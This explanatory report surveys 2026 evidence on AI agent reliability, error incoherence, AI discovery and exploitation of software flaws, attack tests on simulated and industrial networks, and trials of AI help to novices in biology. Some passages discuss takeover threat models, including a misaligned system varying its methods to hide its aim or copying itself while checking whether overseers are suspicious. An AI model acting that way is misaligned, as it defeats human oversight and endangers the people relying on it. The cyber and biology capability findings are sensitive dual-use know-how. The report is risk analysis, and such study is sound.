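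Hong's result is more telling because the models were so new. However, an employer's standard is demanding. A report can be mostly correct and still need too much editing for a manager to accept it. Epoch's research work is also a small sample of what people do for a living. The result shows that the best agents cannot yet replace these employees, but the agents might still help those employees, or someone with lower standards and a harmful purpose.

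The kinds of failure have also changed. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) comes close to calling Fable 5.2 an artificial general intelligence, which it defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. Mollick still found the model well behind people on important parts of many tasks, but wrote that simple errors and hallucinations (invented facts) no longer explained the gaps. This makes supervision harder, because a reviewer can catch an invented reference by looking it up but may take months to notice a poor choice of research question.

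### Do errors on long tasks follow a pattern?

Catastrophic risk depends on how agents fail as well as how often. Errors that consistently push toward the same outcome could add up to the steady pursuit of a goal nobody wanted, while errors that vary unpredictably are more likely to cause accidents. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), a paper by researchers affiliated with Anthropic, tries to measure which kind is more common. Its name comes from a 2023 theory that more intelligent entities behave less coherently, so that no single goal describes what they do.

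The method is to give a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from run to run, such as a tendency to choose one particular wrong answer. Variance is the scatter between runs. The share of the total error that comes from variance is the model's "error-incoherence". Suppose the correct answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0%. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half averages 10, so it has no bias and a variance of 9. Its total error is also 9, but its incoherence is 100%.

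The researchers found that the longer models reasoned and acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. In an artificial setting, variance also made up a larger share of the remaining error in larger models. The paper concludes that failures on long, difficult tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

If that is right, it weakens the case that unreliable agents could take over, since a takeover would need many actions that serve the same end. But there are reasons not to rely on it too heavily. Incoherence is the share of error due to variance, so it can rise even when both bias and variance fall. If squared bias fell from 8 to 1 and variance fell from 2 to 1, total error would fall from 10 to 2, but incoherence would rise from 20% to 50%. We could not tell from that increase whether the model had become more or less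 dangerous.

Bias can also be a systematic error with no aim behind it, as when a model always confuses miles with kilometres. And a system with an unwanted aim might try a different method on each run, which a measure based only on its methods would count as scatter.

Whether an agent's errors look systematic or incoherent can also depend on what the evaluator records. Most sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures. If the evaluator records only pass or fail, an agent that fails six times out of six has a purely systematic error. But it may have failed in six different ways, which a study of its individual actions would count as incoherent. Many of these sets also pair weak models with tasks far too hard for them, or strong models with easy tasks, so the outcome was predictable.

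Scattered errors offer little protection against misuse when results can be checked, because the user can keep retrying, as calculated earlier. Systematic errors are a greater obstacle to misuse. Accidents are different because an agent in charge of a vital system may behave well in a hundred tests and then do something it did in none of them.

### A brief phase or a lasting gap

Some people who follow this evidence think unreliability will be a brief phase. Horizons have kept growing exponentially, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because those at 50% and 80% have. Opus 5.5's better evaluation designs suggest that judgement is improving too. AI may also be speeding up its own development. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for such acceleration, which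 is overall progress at twice the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much.

Very long tasks may also be less of a barrier than they seem. In a March essay, Cotra points out that most long projects consist of shorter tasks, so agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might divide up much larger projects among themselves, with some acting as managers. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who lack the wider context might take two months. But agents are cheap to run and patient, and could keep far more detailed records than human teams.

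How long the phase would last depends on how much reliability a project needs. If the 50% horizon doubles every four months and the 80% horizon stays at a quarter of it, the 80% horizon will reach today's 50% level in eight months. At the same pace, the 99% horizon would take two to more than three years to get there, given the range of estimates described earlier. An attacker who can tolerate failures would benefit long before anyone could trust an agent with a power grid, or before a misaligned system could rely on a long plan that allows no mistakes.

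On the other reading, the gap will last on work that nobody can check quickly, because reinforcement learning needs a score and it may take months to tell whether a research direction or a political strategy was any good. The near-absence of reliability gains on GAIA fits this view, as does the failure of the strongest models to meet Epoch's standard. In that case, narrow abilities such as finding software flaws would keep improving while open-ended plans remained fragile, which is roughly the unreliable-agent world. Even then, a single threat pathway could include both kinds of work. An agent that copies itself to a new computer can check whether the copy is running, but it has no comparable test of whether its overseers have become suspicious.

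The present data cannot settle how fast agents' judgement is changing, because METR has tested it on only a few kinds of task. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish. A useful experiment would give each new generation of models the same open-ended assignments, mix their work with that of human professionals, and have experts grade everything without knowing who or what produced it. The experts would need to grade some of the work again months later, once the consequences of early decisions were visible.

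Repeated runs on tasks that take people a week or more would also help, if the testers published how many tasks an agent completed every time and how many it completed only once. These counts can't be worked out from the 80% horizon alone. Measuring 99% reliability directly is even harder. METR says it would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few faulty ones could distort the result.

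Researchers could record when agents first match professionals on checkable tasks of a given length, and when they first do so on comparable tasks that require human judgement. The delay between the two may be the most informative figure. If it stayed at about a year, agents would be catching up in every field, but later in some. If it grew with each generation of models, that would be evidence of a lasting gap.

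## Tests of AI at finding software flaws

Finding software flaws is the clearest example of an ability that stays dangerous even when agents are unreliable. Attackers can search in private, can often test what they find, and may need only one success.

Most of the published tests come from AI developers and security companies, which benefit when their results look impressive. But outsiders can check many of these claims, because a program's maintainers can confirm whether a reported flaw exists.

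### A 2025 experiment with o3

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, the security researcher Sean Heelan tested whether o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, could find a flaw in Linux that he had already found by hand. Linux is an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Heelan gave the model about 3,300 lines of code, told it what general kind of flaw to look for, and repeated the same request 100 times. The model had no tools and could not run the code.

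o3 found the flaw in 8 runs and concluded in 66 that there was none. Heelan counted another 28 reports as false alarms, so the published figures add up to 102. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and the older Sonnet 3.5 never found it.

o3 missed the flaw in more than nine out of ten runs, so a single run is unreliable. If runs are independent, 36 of them give a 95% chance of finding the flaw at least once. The main drawback is the time an expert spends on false alarms, since only about one in five of the flaws o3 reported was real.

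Heelan then supplied about 12,000 lines of code, and o3 found the flaw in one of 100 runs. At that rate, it would take about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of finding the flaw at least once. In the other runs, o3 also reported a similar flaw that Heelan had not known about, and it was real. Heelan put the ratio of real findings to noise at about one to 50.

The experiment depended on Heelan's skill. Heelan, an expert, had chosen the code, named the kind of flaw and recognised the one new finding among the false reports. A novice with the same reports might have discarded it. Heelan concluded that o3 could make expert researchers much more efficient but was not about to replace them. Some of o3's reports on the original flaw also showed that Heelan's proposed repair was incomplete.

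### Claude Mythos Preview

By 2026, agents could do much of the checking themselves. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested the model before its limited release in April. Each copy of the model worked with a program and its source code in an environment sealed off from the internet. It read the code, looked for possible flaws and ran the program to test them. It then reported either a flaw, with a demonstration, or that it had found none. Different copies took different files, and a final copy screened out reports of trivial problems. After people gave the first instruction, almost all the searches ran without them.

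A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. One was a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody can know beforehand which run will succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, cost about $10,000 and uncovered a flaw that human reviewers and automated testing tools had missed for 16 years.

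In a broader test, the researchers ran Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 entry points into roughly a thousand open-source projects, and graded the worst crash it could cause on a five-level scale. It reached the top level, complete control of the program, on ten targets, or about one run in 700. Many of the other entry points may have contained no serious flaw, so the other runs shouldn't all be counted as failures. Still, ten such results are valuable to an attacker, and the other runs only add to the expense. Two earlier Anthropic models each reached the third level once and never went higher.

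Mythos Preview improved even more at turning known flaws into exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had built working exploits from a set of flaws in the Firefox web browser only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it built working exploits 181 times and gained partial control in another 29 cases. But it could not exploit every flaw it found, such as one in software that cloud providers use to keep customers apart.

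Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this work. Carlini and colleagues attribute its ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Unreliable agents would lack some of that autonomy, so if agents had stopped improving at long tasks in 2025, some of the later gains in exploit building might never have come. The o3 result suggests that the ability would still have existed in a form that cost more and relied more on experts.

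#### How much people still had to do

Anthropic's team focused on errors in how programs handle memory, partly because an automatic tool can separate real errors of this kind from imagined ones almost perfectly. All 112 reports from Opus 4.6 that Anthropic sent to Firefox's developers described real errors.

Many other flaws do not make a program crash. A program that shows one customer another customer's records, for instance, may be running exactly as written, and only someone who knows what it should do will see the problem. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a project that covers a wider range of reports. Engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed every report by hand before passing it on, because the models produced many false positives.

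Anthropic also hired contractors to validate its reports before sending them out. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases, and were within one level in 98%. If the remaining findings are similar, they include more than a thousand critical flaws. Anthropic needed these checks to avoid flooding volunteers with bad reports, but an attacker can skip them and use whichever flaws work.

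Less skilled people may also be able to use such a model. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. This is an anecdote about a few engineers who had expert colleagues nearby. A trial with ordinary computer users would be better evidence of how much the model helps novices.

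### A search through Linux

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, reports that a single run validated 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and generated patches for them. The run used $1.2 million worth of OpenAI's cybersecurity model. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) gives the cost as roughly $1,280 per flaw.

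*OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) explains how the system divided the work among several kinds of agent. Scouts picked promising parts of the code, and analysts looked there for suspicious logic. Other agents tried to reproduce each suspected flaw on an isolated virtual machine. The last group tried to build exploits and drafted patches for people to review. The system reproduced 1,724 flaws and built working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%.

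The search covered millions of lines of code, but it consisted of short tasks with frequent checks, the design that does better in the earlier calculations. Human researchers took part only at the end, when they reviewed the findings before reporting them to the kernel's maintainers, according to an Axios report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026).

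The 948 flaws are less alarming than they sound, for two reasons. About a third were already under public discussion (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*). All of them are also "local", meaning that they let someone who already has limited access to a machine take full control of it, but don't give an outsider that initial access.

Repetition alone does not explain the result. With the same set-up, an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, exploited only 166 flaws, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). The stronger model exploited almost six times as many, which fits the evidence that retries help little on tasks beyond a model's ability. If agents' narrow abilities kept growing while they stayed unreliable, as the thought experiment assumes, they could therefore exploit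 more flaws.

GPT-6 Cyber, the model behind these results, often fails at individual tasks. It succeeded 48.5% of the time on ExploitGym, an OpenAI test of whether a model can exploit a flaw it has been told about. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI nevertheless raised its rating of the cybersecurity risk from "High" for the previous version to "Critical". *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first offered the model only to a small number of approved customers because of concerns about misuse. OpenAI writes in its announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, that it trained the model to stay within the limits that security researchers set for a search.

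OpenAI also reports that the model found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's developer, classified as high severity. OpenAI says Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after receiving the reports. As Bot Mutiny points out, all of these figures come from OpenAI's own tests.

### Longer attacks on simulated networks

Finding a flaw is only one step in most attacks. An intruder may then have to steal passwords, move between computers and locate something worth taking or damaging. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built two simulated networks to measure how far agents could get through such an attack. One represents a company and takes 32 steps to attack, while the other represents an industrial control system and takes seven.

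*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. On the company network, with a budget of ten million tokens per run, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, the newest. The best single run, which had a larger budget, completed 22 steps. Those steps would take a human expert roughly six hours, and the whole attack would take about 14.

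The chain formula can roughly convert these averages into success rates per step. If all steps were equally hard and a run ended at its first failure, an average of 1.7 steps would correspond to a rate of about 63%, and an average of 9.8 to about 91%. At 91%, about one run in 20 would complete all 32 steps. Real steps differ in difficulty, so the true chance could be much lower if a later step was beyond the model.

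Raising the agents' budget from ten million to 100 million tokens also improved performance by up to 59%, and the researchers saw no sign of a plateau. The person running the agent needed no special skill to get this benefit. Long attacks on company networks were therefore hard for the agents of early 2026, but spending more on tokens could make up for part of their unreliability.

The industrial network was harder. The most recent models tested completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run completed more than three. These tests covered only models from before Mythos Preview, so they are better evidence of how fast agents have improved than of what agents can do now.

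### Tests against industrial systems

Later tests on industrial systems gave much higher scores, though they measured different things. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Frenos, a company that sells cybersecurity products, tested ten unnamed models in October 2026. Frenos examined whether the models could plan attacks on systems such as the software that monitors water treatment. The models received information about a target and had to work out the steps toward a given objective. In 2,520 of the nearly 17,000 tests, the models tried to produce a complete plan.

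| Models in the Frenos test | Share of complete plans that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Three best models | About 90% |
| Three other models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

The results vary too widely to support any single statement about what "AI" can do in this field. Outsiders also cannot tell why three leading models scored below an open-weight one. They may have planned badly or refused to help. Frenos used a fairly simple set-up, and its co-founder Harry Thomas told reporters that a better one could have raised the scores.

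More importantly, the models only wrote plans. A plan that is correct on paper can still fail when a password has changed or a machine responds unexpectedly. The Frenos result is therefore better evidence about AI as an adviser to skilled attackers than about agents that attack by themselves. Frenos also has a commercial interest in worrying the operators of such systems.

Booz Allen, a consulting firm that also sells cybersecurity services, had AI agents attack equipment in an isolated laboratory. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that the agents met every objective in eight scenarios. They moved physical machinery and adapted when something blocked them. The agents took just over 16 minutes to get from a breach at the edge of the network to the industrial controls.

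This result differs sharply from the British institute's, which came from models released by February. Stronger models probably explain part of the difference, but the two laboratories set different tasks, and eight scenarios is a small sample. The Booz Allen test is evidence against the assumption that industrial equipment is too unfamiliar for current agents. It is weaker evidence of how often they would succeed in working plants, which differ from one another and have staff who might notice the agents.

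Researchers at Forescout, another security company, used Claude to adapt an existing attack on one industrial controller to work on a different model of controller. The work took hours and cost hundreds of dollars, and it left the device permanently unusable (Kovacs, 2026, *Experiment*). Water utilities, among others, use such controllers (Jones, 2026, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*).

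The attempt destroyed the device, so it would have been useless to an intruder who wanted to control it secretly, but it might have satisfied one who only wanted to cause damage. Unreliability is therefore a weaker safeguard against sabotage than against espionage or extortion, which require the intruder to keep the system running.

### From a flaw to a catastrophe

Even a thousand exploits would not cause a catastrophe on their own. To cause a lasting failure of a vital service, attackers would have to get into the right systems, stay there, produce a harmful physical effect and prevent a quick recovery. The tests cover some of these stages much more thoroughly than others.

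These tests are most informative about whether AI can help attackers gain access. The Linux flaws are useful only to an attacker who is already inside the system, but Mythos Preview also built an exploit that gave full control of a server to someone with no account on it. If the flaw is in common software, a single successful search may give an attacker an exploit that works on every machine running the same version. But attackers don't always need to find a flaw. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) mentions real intrusions into water and energy systems that required no exploit.

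Staying inside a network is harder for an unreliable agent because its mistakes may expose it. Security professionals partly disagree. Paul Shaver of the security firm Armadin told Sabin that agents can already explore a network and analyse its data without necessarily setting off alarms. Thomas added that AI has unlimited patience, which would help an attacker who proceeds slowly. But industrial systems are sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands, so a clumsy agent might interrupt production before it learned enough to do lasting harm. The interruption could be serious even though the attack failed.

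Causing physical harm requires knowledge of the particular plant. Opening a valve may do nothing in one place and cause an accident in another, and automatic safety systems or alert staff may intervene. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* reports that Dragos, an industrial security company, found several government-linked groups collecting configuration and alarm files in 2025 to learn how physical processes worked. The groups evidently did not think access alone was enough.

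AI may make this knowledge easier to obtain. According to Help Net Security, the security company Kaspersky believes that industrial firms are already giving public AI models their technical problems, and predicts that attackers will eventually benefit from the knowledge that builds up there. Nobody has measured how much a model's general knowledge of industry helps at a specific site.

At this stage, attackers also lose the advantage of private, repeated attempts. An attacker can download Linux and test an exploit a thousand times, but few could buy a copy of a power station to test on. They could practise on single devices or in a simulation, but the real plant might behave differently. A government might be able to build a realistic replica, but a small criminal group usually could not. This part of the pathway is therefore much more open to well-funded attackers with their own engineers.

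None of these tests measures how well a target could recover from an attack. If staff can restart a water plant by hand within a day, the attack is harmful but falls far short of a catastrophe. It would be worse if attackers damaged equipment that takes months to replace, or struck so many places at once that repair crews and spare parts ran out. US agencies warned in August 2026 that attacks on poorly protected controllers could have "cascading impacts across interconnected systems" (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). How far such failures would spread depends more on spare capacity and emergency planning than on the ability of any AI model.

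### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Defenders can use the same tools. Carlini and colleagues compare AI models to fuzzers, which are programs that feed random input to software and watch for crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers to some extent, as people feared when they first appeared, but they are now a standard part of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to follow the same course, because developers will be able to remove flaws before they release a program. They concede that attackers could benefit more in the short term and that the transition "may be tumultuous".

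A software developer also has to find and fix a flaw only once to protect everyone who installs the update. At OpenAI's prices, searching the whole Linux kernel costs less than many companies spend on security in a year. People were already publicly discussing a third of OpenAI's Linux findings, which suggests that different searchers often find the same flaws. This is mildly encouraging, because each repair would then remove a flaw that an attacker might have found. Searchers' findings would overlap less for flaws that only the strongest models can find.

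Repairs have to keep pace, however. When Carlini and colleagues published their results, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found, partly because people had to validate the reports first. According to Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release*, the number of flaws per Linux release rose from around 500 to roughly 1,200 in version 7.0 and nearly 2,000 in version 7.2, and the volume is overwhelming developers. Many of these are old flaws that AI has found, so the rise does not mean that Linux has become less secure. TechSpot (2026) describes the figures as flaws fixed in each release, so they also measure progress on repairs. OpenAI reports that the maintainers are quickly patching the flaws it has found.

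AI can also write patches, but less dependably than it finds flaws. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious, complex flaws. They varied the instructions, the accuracy of the information supplied and the amount of feedback. A patch counted as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Both models had low success rates. Their patches often blocked only some of the known exploits, or passed the tests without removing the underlying cause.

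The three researchers work for 1Password, a security company, and chose difficult cases. They also tested models weaker than GPT-6 Cyber, so current success rates may be higher. But their result suggests that exploits will remain easier to check than patches. An attacker needs to show that an exploit works once, which a computer can usually confirm, while a defender needs a patch that withstands every attack and leaves the rest of the program intact, which no single test can establish. As with the programming problems that Stroebl and colleagues studied, passing a limited set of tests is weak evidence that code is correct.

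For this reason, unreliable AI may favour attackers more than reliable AI would. Attackers can discard bad exploits automatically, while defenders rely on a limited number of skilled people to examine each patch. Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that AI can still help with repairs on a large scale if engineers who know the code supervise it closely. The need for skilled reviewers would remain a bottleneck unless agents could be trusted to write and check patches without supervision.

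A good patch also protects only those who install it. Sabin reports that many operators of vital services are short of staff and money, and that even testing or upgrading their systems can interrupt those services. Some flaws at water plants and factories will therefore remain unpatched long after a fix exists. Publishing the fix may help attackers for a while, because they can use it to find the flaw. Mythos Preview can write working exploits for known flaws that many users have not yet patched.

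Developers have tried to give defenders a head start by restricting their strongest models. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview to selected companies and open-source developers, and OpenAI did much the same with GPT-6 Cyber. This helps only until attackers have similar models. TechSpot reports that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has helped find more than 1,000 critical flaws in major open-source projects, so the ability is no longer confined to a few American companies. Open-weight models still lag at planning industrial attacks. In the Frenos test, the best one scored 36%, while the three leading models scored about 90%.

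The balance therefore probably differs between kinds of software. Browsers and cloud services update quickly and have large security teams, so AI searches for flaws could leave them safer within a few years. Old industrial equipment is in a much worse position because its owners may need years to replace it, while open-weight models may match the ability of restricted ones within months.

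## Trials of AI assistance in biology

Biological advice is harder to check than a software exploit. Someone has to follow it in a laboratory, with materials that cost money, and may wait days or weeks to find out whether it worked. The biological risk therefore depends on how much AI improves people's laboratory work, as well as on how much biological information a model can provide.

AI can help in two ways. Chatbots advise a person by explaining procedures, suggesting materials and helping to work out why an experiment failed, which could increase the number of people who can do what experts already do. Biological design models learn from large collections of biological data and propose new proteins or whole genomes (the complete genetic material of an organism or virus). They could help people who already have laboratory skills to make something new.

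Neither kind of help requires an agent that can work alone for long, so both could keep improving even if agents never became reliable.

### From quizzes to trials

AI models already outscore human experts on written biology tests. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) compared 27 large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) on eight sets of questions. On the text-only part of a difficult virology test, the best score rose more than fourfold between late 2022 and April 2025, and the model o3 scored twice as high as experts. Scores have risen further since. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra answers about 61% of the full virology test correctly when the filters against dangerous biological requests are off. Experts score 21.6%.

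A model's quiz score does not measure uplift, because the quiz does not involve the person using the model. That person might have found the same answer on the internet. A novice might ask a vaguer question than the expert who wrote the test, or follow a wrong answer without noticing. Real research also rarely consists of recalling a single fact, as OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) points out.

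A randomised controlled trial addresses the first problem by randomly dividing people into a group that can use AI and a control group that has only the usual resources, then giving both the same work. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in talent and motivation, so a large difference in results is probably due to the AI. Without a control group, researchers couldn't tell whether a novice who succeeded with a chatbot would have done as well with a textbook and videos.

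The kind of work also matters, as two studies of 2025 models show. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

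The comparison with experts was uneven because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The study was also not fully randomised, since the ten participants who did the written tests alternated between working with AI and without it. Still, a fourfold difference is large. More surprisingly, the models often scored higher alone than the novices who used them. The novices were failing to obtain or submit some answers that the models could get right, even though the tests involved no lab work.

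### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The other study took place in a real laboratory and found a much smaller effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

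After everyone had four hours of training in using chatbots, the researchers randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. Both groups could use search engines, videos and scientific databases. The AI group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

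The participants worked on five tasks that together simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence. They first had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. The last task was to measure genetic material. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they could try as often as they liked.

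Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with AI either greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it.

The interval is wide because only nine people succeeded. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can change the result. As in the chain formula, even people who do fairly well on each task rarely complete all three.

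The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. The largest difference was in keeping cells alive, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and this difference was significant. The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days earlier.

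After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task of this kind was 1.42 times as high with AI as without it, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value is in this range.) They also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, more people reached the step with AI than without it. AI probably helped novices get started and get further, even if few of them finished.

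The trial's planners designed it to detect a much larger effect, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks, but it can't rule out a moderate effect, which might matter if many people tried.

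Hong and colleagues also warn against using the result to estimate the worst case. The participants worked with mid-2025 models that had no special biology software, and most had little practice getting good answers from them. But success was easier than it would be for someone working in secret, because the laboratory was already equipped, the staff had simplified some of the work, and nobody had to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one continuous project.

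Trials like this one are rare and quickly go out of date. METR (2026) reports that the trial took four people more than a year, and that a shortage of people who can organise such trials is a bigger obstacle than money. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, the AI companies had replaced the models it tested.

### Was hands-on skill the only barrier?

Many biologists think that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain from practice and struggle to put into words. For example, a trained biologist may notice that cells look unhealthy before any instrument shows it. If this is the main barrier, better chatbots will not help novices much, because the knowledge that novices lack is not written down. Some people took Active Site's result as confirmation of this view. Others thought that the models of mid-2025 were not good enough.

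The trial contains evidence both for and against the view that tacit knowledge is a barrier. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot, which suggests that they needed to see how people do the work. Heavy users of AI were no better at keeping cells alive than light users. But that task was supposed to depend strongly on tacit knowledge, and more than half of the people without AI managed it. Video, practice and unlimited attempts were evidently enough for many of them.

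In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and the research institute RAND published an analysis of what the chatbots had told the participants. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how the team compared the conversations with the participants' laboratory notebooks. The team concentrated on the DNA task because part of it is desk work. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and a suitable method for joining them.

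The original study counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Many of them had also requested wrong ones, and the notebooks showed that they often used the wrong ones. The new count is quite different from the original, which had made hands-on skill seem to be the bottleneck because only 12 of the 56 finished.

| Stage of the DNA task | People in the AI group who reached it |
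|---|---|
| Began the trial | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 65 people who did not succeed, 48 had never requested materials or had made a choice that could not have worked, regardless of their manual skill. The other 17 had a workable plan but still failed. Among the 29 people with a workable plan, the success rate was 41%, compared with 21% under the original count.

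The bad choices were partly due to the chatbots. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models often gave incorrect advice and did much worse when participants wrote their questions poorly. The 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most. If all 60 people who requested materials had started from a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12.

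The 41% figure is probably too high. People who made the right choices may also have been more careful in the laboratory, so the others might have done worse than 41% even with perfect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues describe 41% as an upper figure. The analysis shows that newer models give better advice on this task, but not that novices would follow it. Zhang and colleagues found that participants often gave a worse answer even when their model could answer correctly.

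Wrong advice was therefore a barrier in the DNA task, which contradicts the claim that hands-on skill was the only one. This barrier is shrinking. But practical skill was a barrier too, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. The DNA task was also only one of the three core tasks, and improving one step has a limited effect if the others stay weak.

### Routine laboratory judgement

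A laboratory adviser also has to interpret unclear results and decide what to try next. Three tests from autumn 2026 measure how well AI does this without a person to correct it.

OpenAI built BioBasicsBench with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that the benchmark's 100 routine tasks use raw experimental data because the images in scientific papers are usually cleaner than the ones scientists see every day. *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication DeepTech, reports that GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points, up from 43.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, when both could reason at length.

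Some of the remaining errors would ruin an experiment. In one task, GPT-6 Astra correctly saw two different patterns in an image but mixed up what they stood for, and so picked the wrong sample. In another, it overlooked some bacterial colonies and counted empty spots as colonies, which made its total about 12% too high. OpenAI cautions that the higher score does not mean the model's judgement is dependable in a laboratory.

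Choosing the next experiment is even harder. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) describes 20 tasks that the company Gamow Labs made from real records in drug discovery and genetics. (An older quiz has almost the same name.) Each agent had to recommend what a laboratory should do, given the records that existed when the laboratory had to decide. Each task had 20 to 22 yes-or-no scoring criteria, based on what the laboratory actually decided.

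The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met 40.8% and 40.5% of the criteria. The five agents together met 47% of the criteria that required saying what something was, but only 21% of those that required a choice or a ranking. None of them met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. As in the earlier mathematics tests, failures tended to overlap, and all five agents missed the same 182 of the 406 criteria.

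In a follow-up, Reilly and colleagues took five central decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task, pointing to evidence that the agent already had. GPT-6 Astra then got all five right. One hint advised it to prioritize the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a mere correlate. The model had the necessary knowledge but had not used it, which is the kind of failure that a skilled partner can correct.

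The people who wrote these hints already knew the right answers, so a scientist with a new problem could not expect to do as well. The results also call for caution because the benchmark has only 20 tasks, each agent attempted every task once, and a laboratory's actual decision is not always the only good one. Gamow Labs also sells this kind of data to AI developers, so it benefits if they think their models need it.

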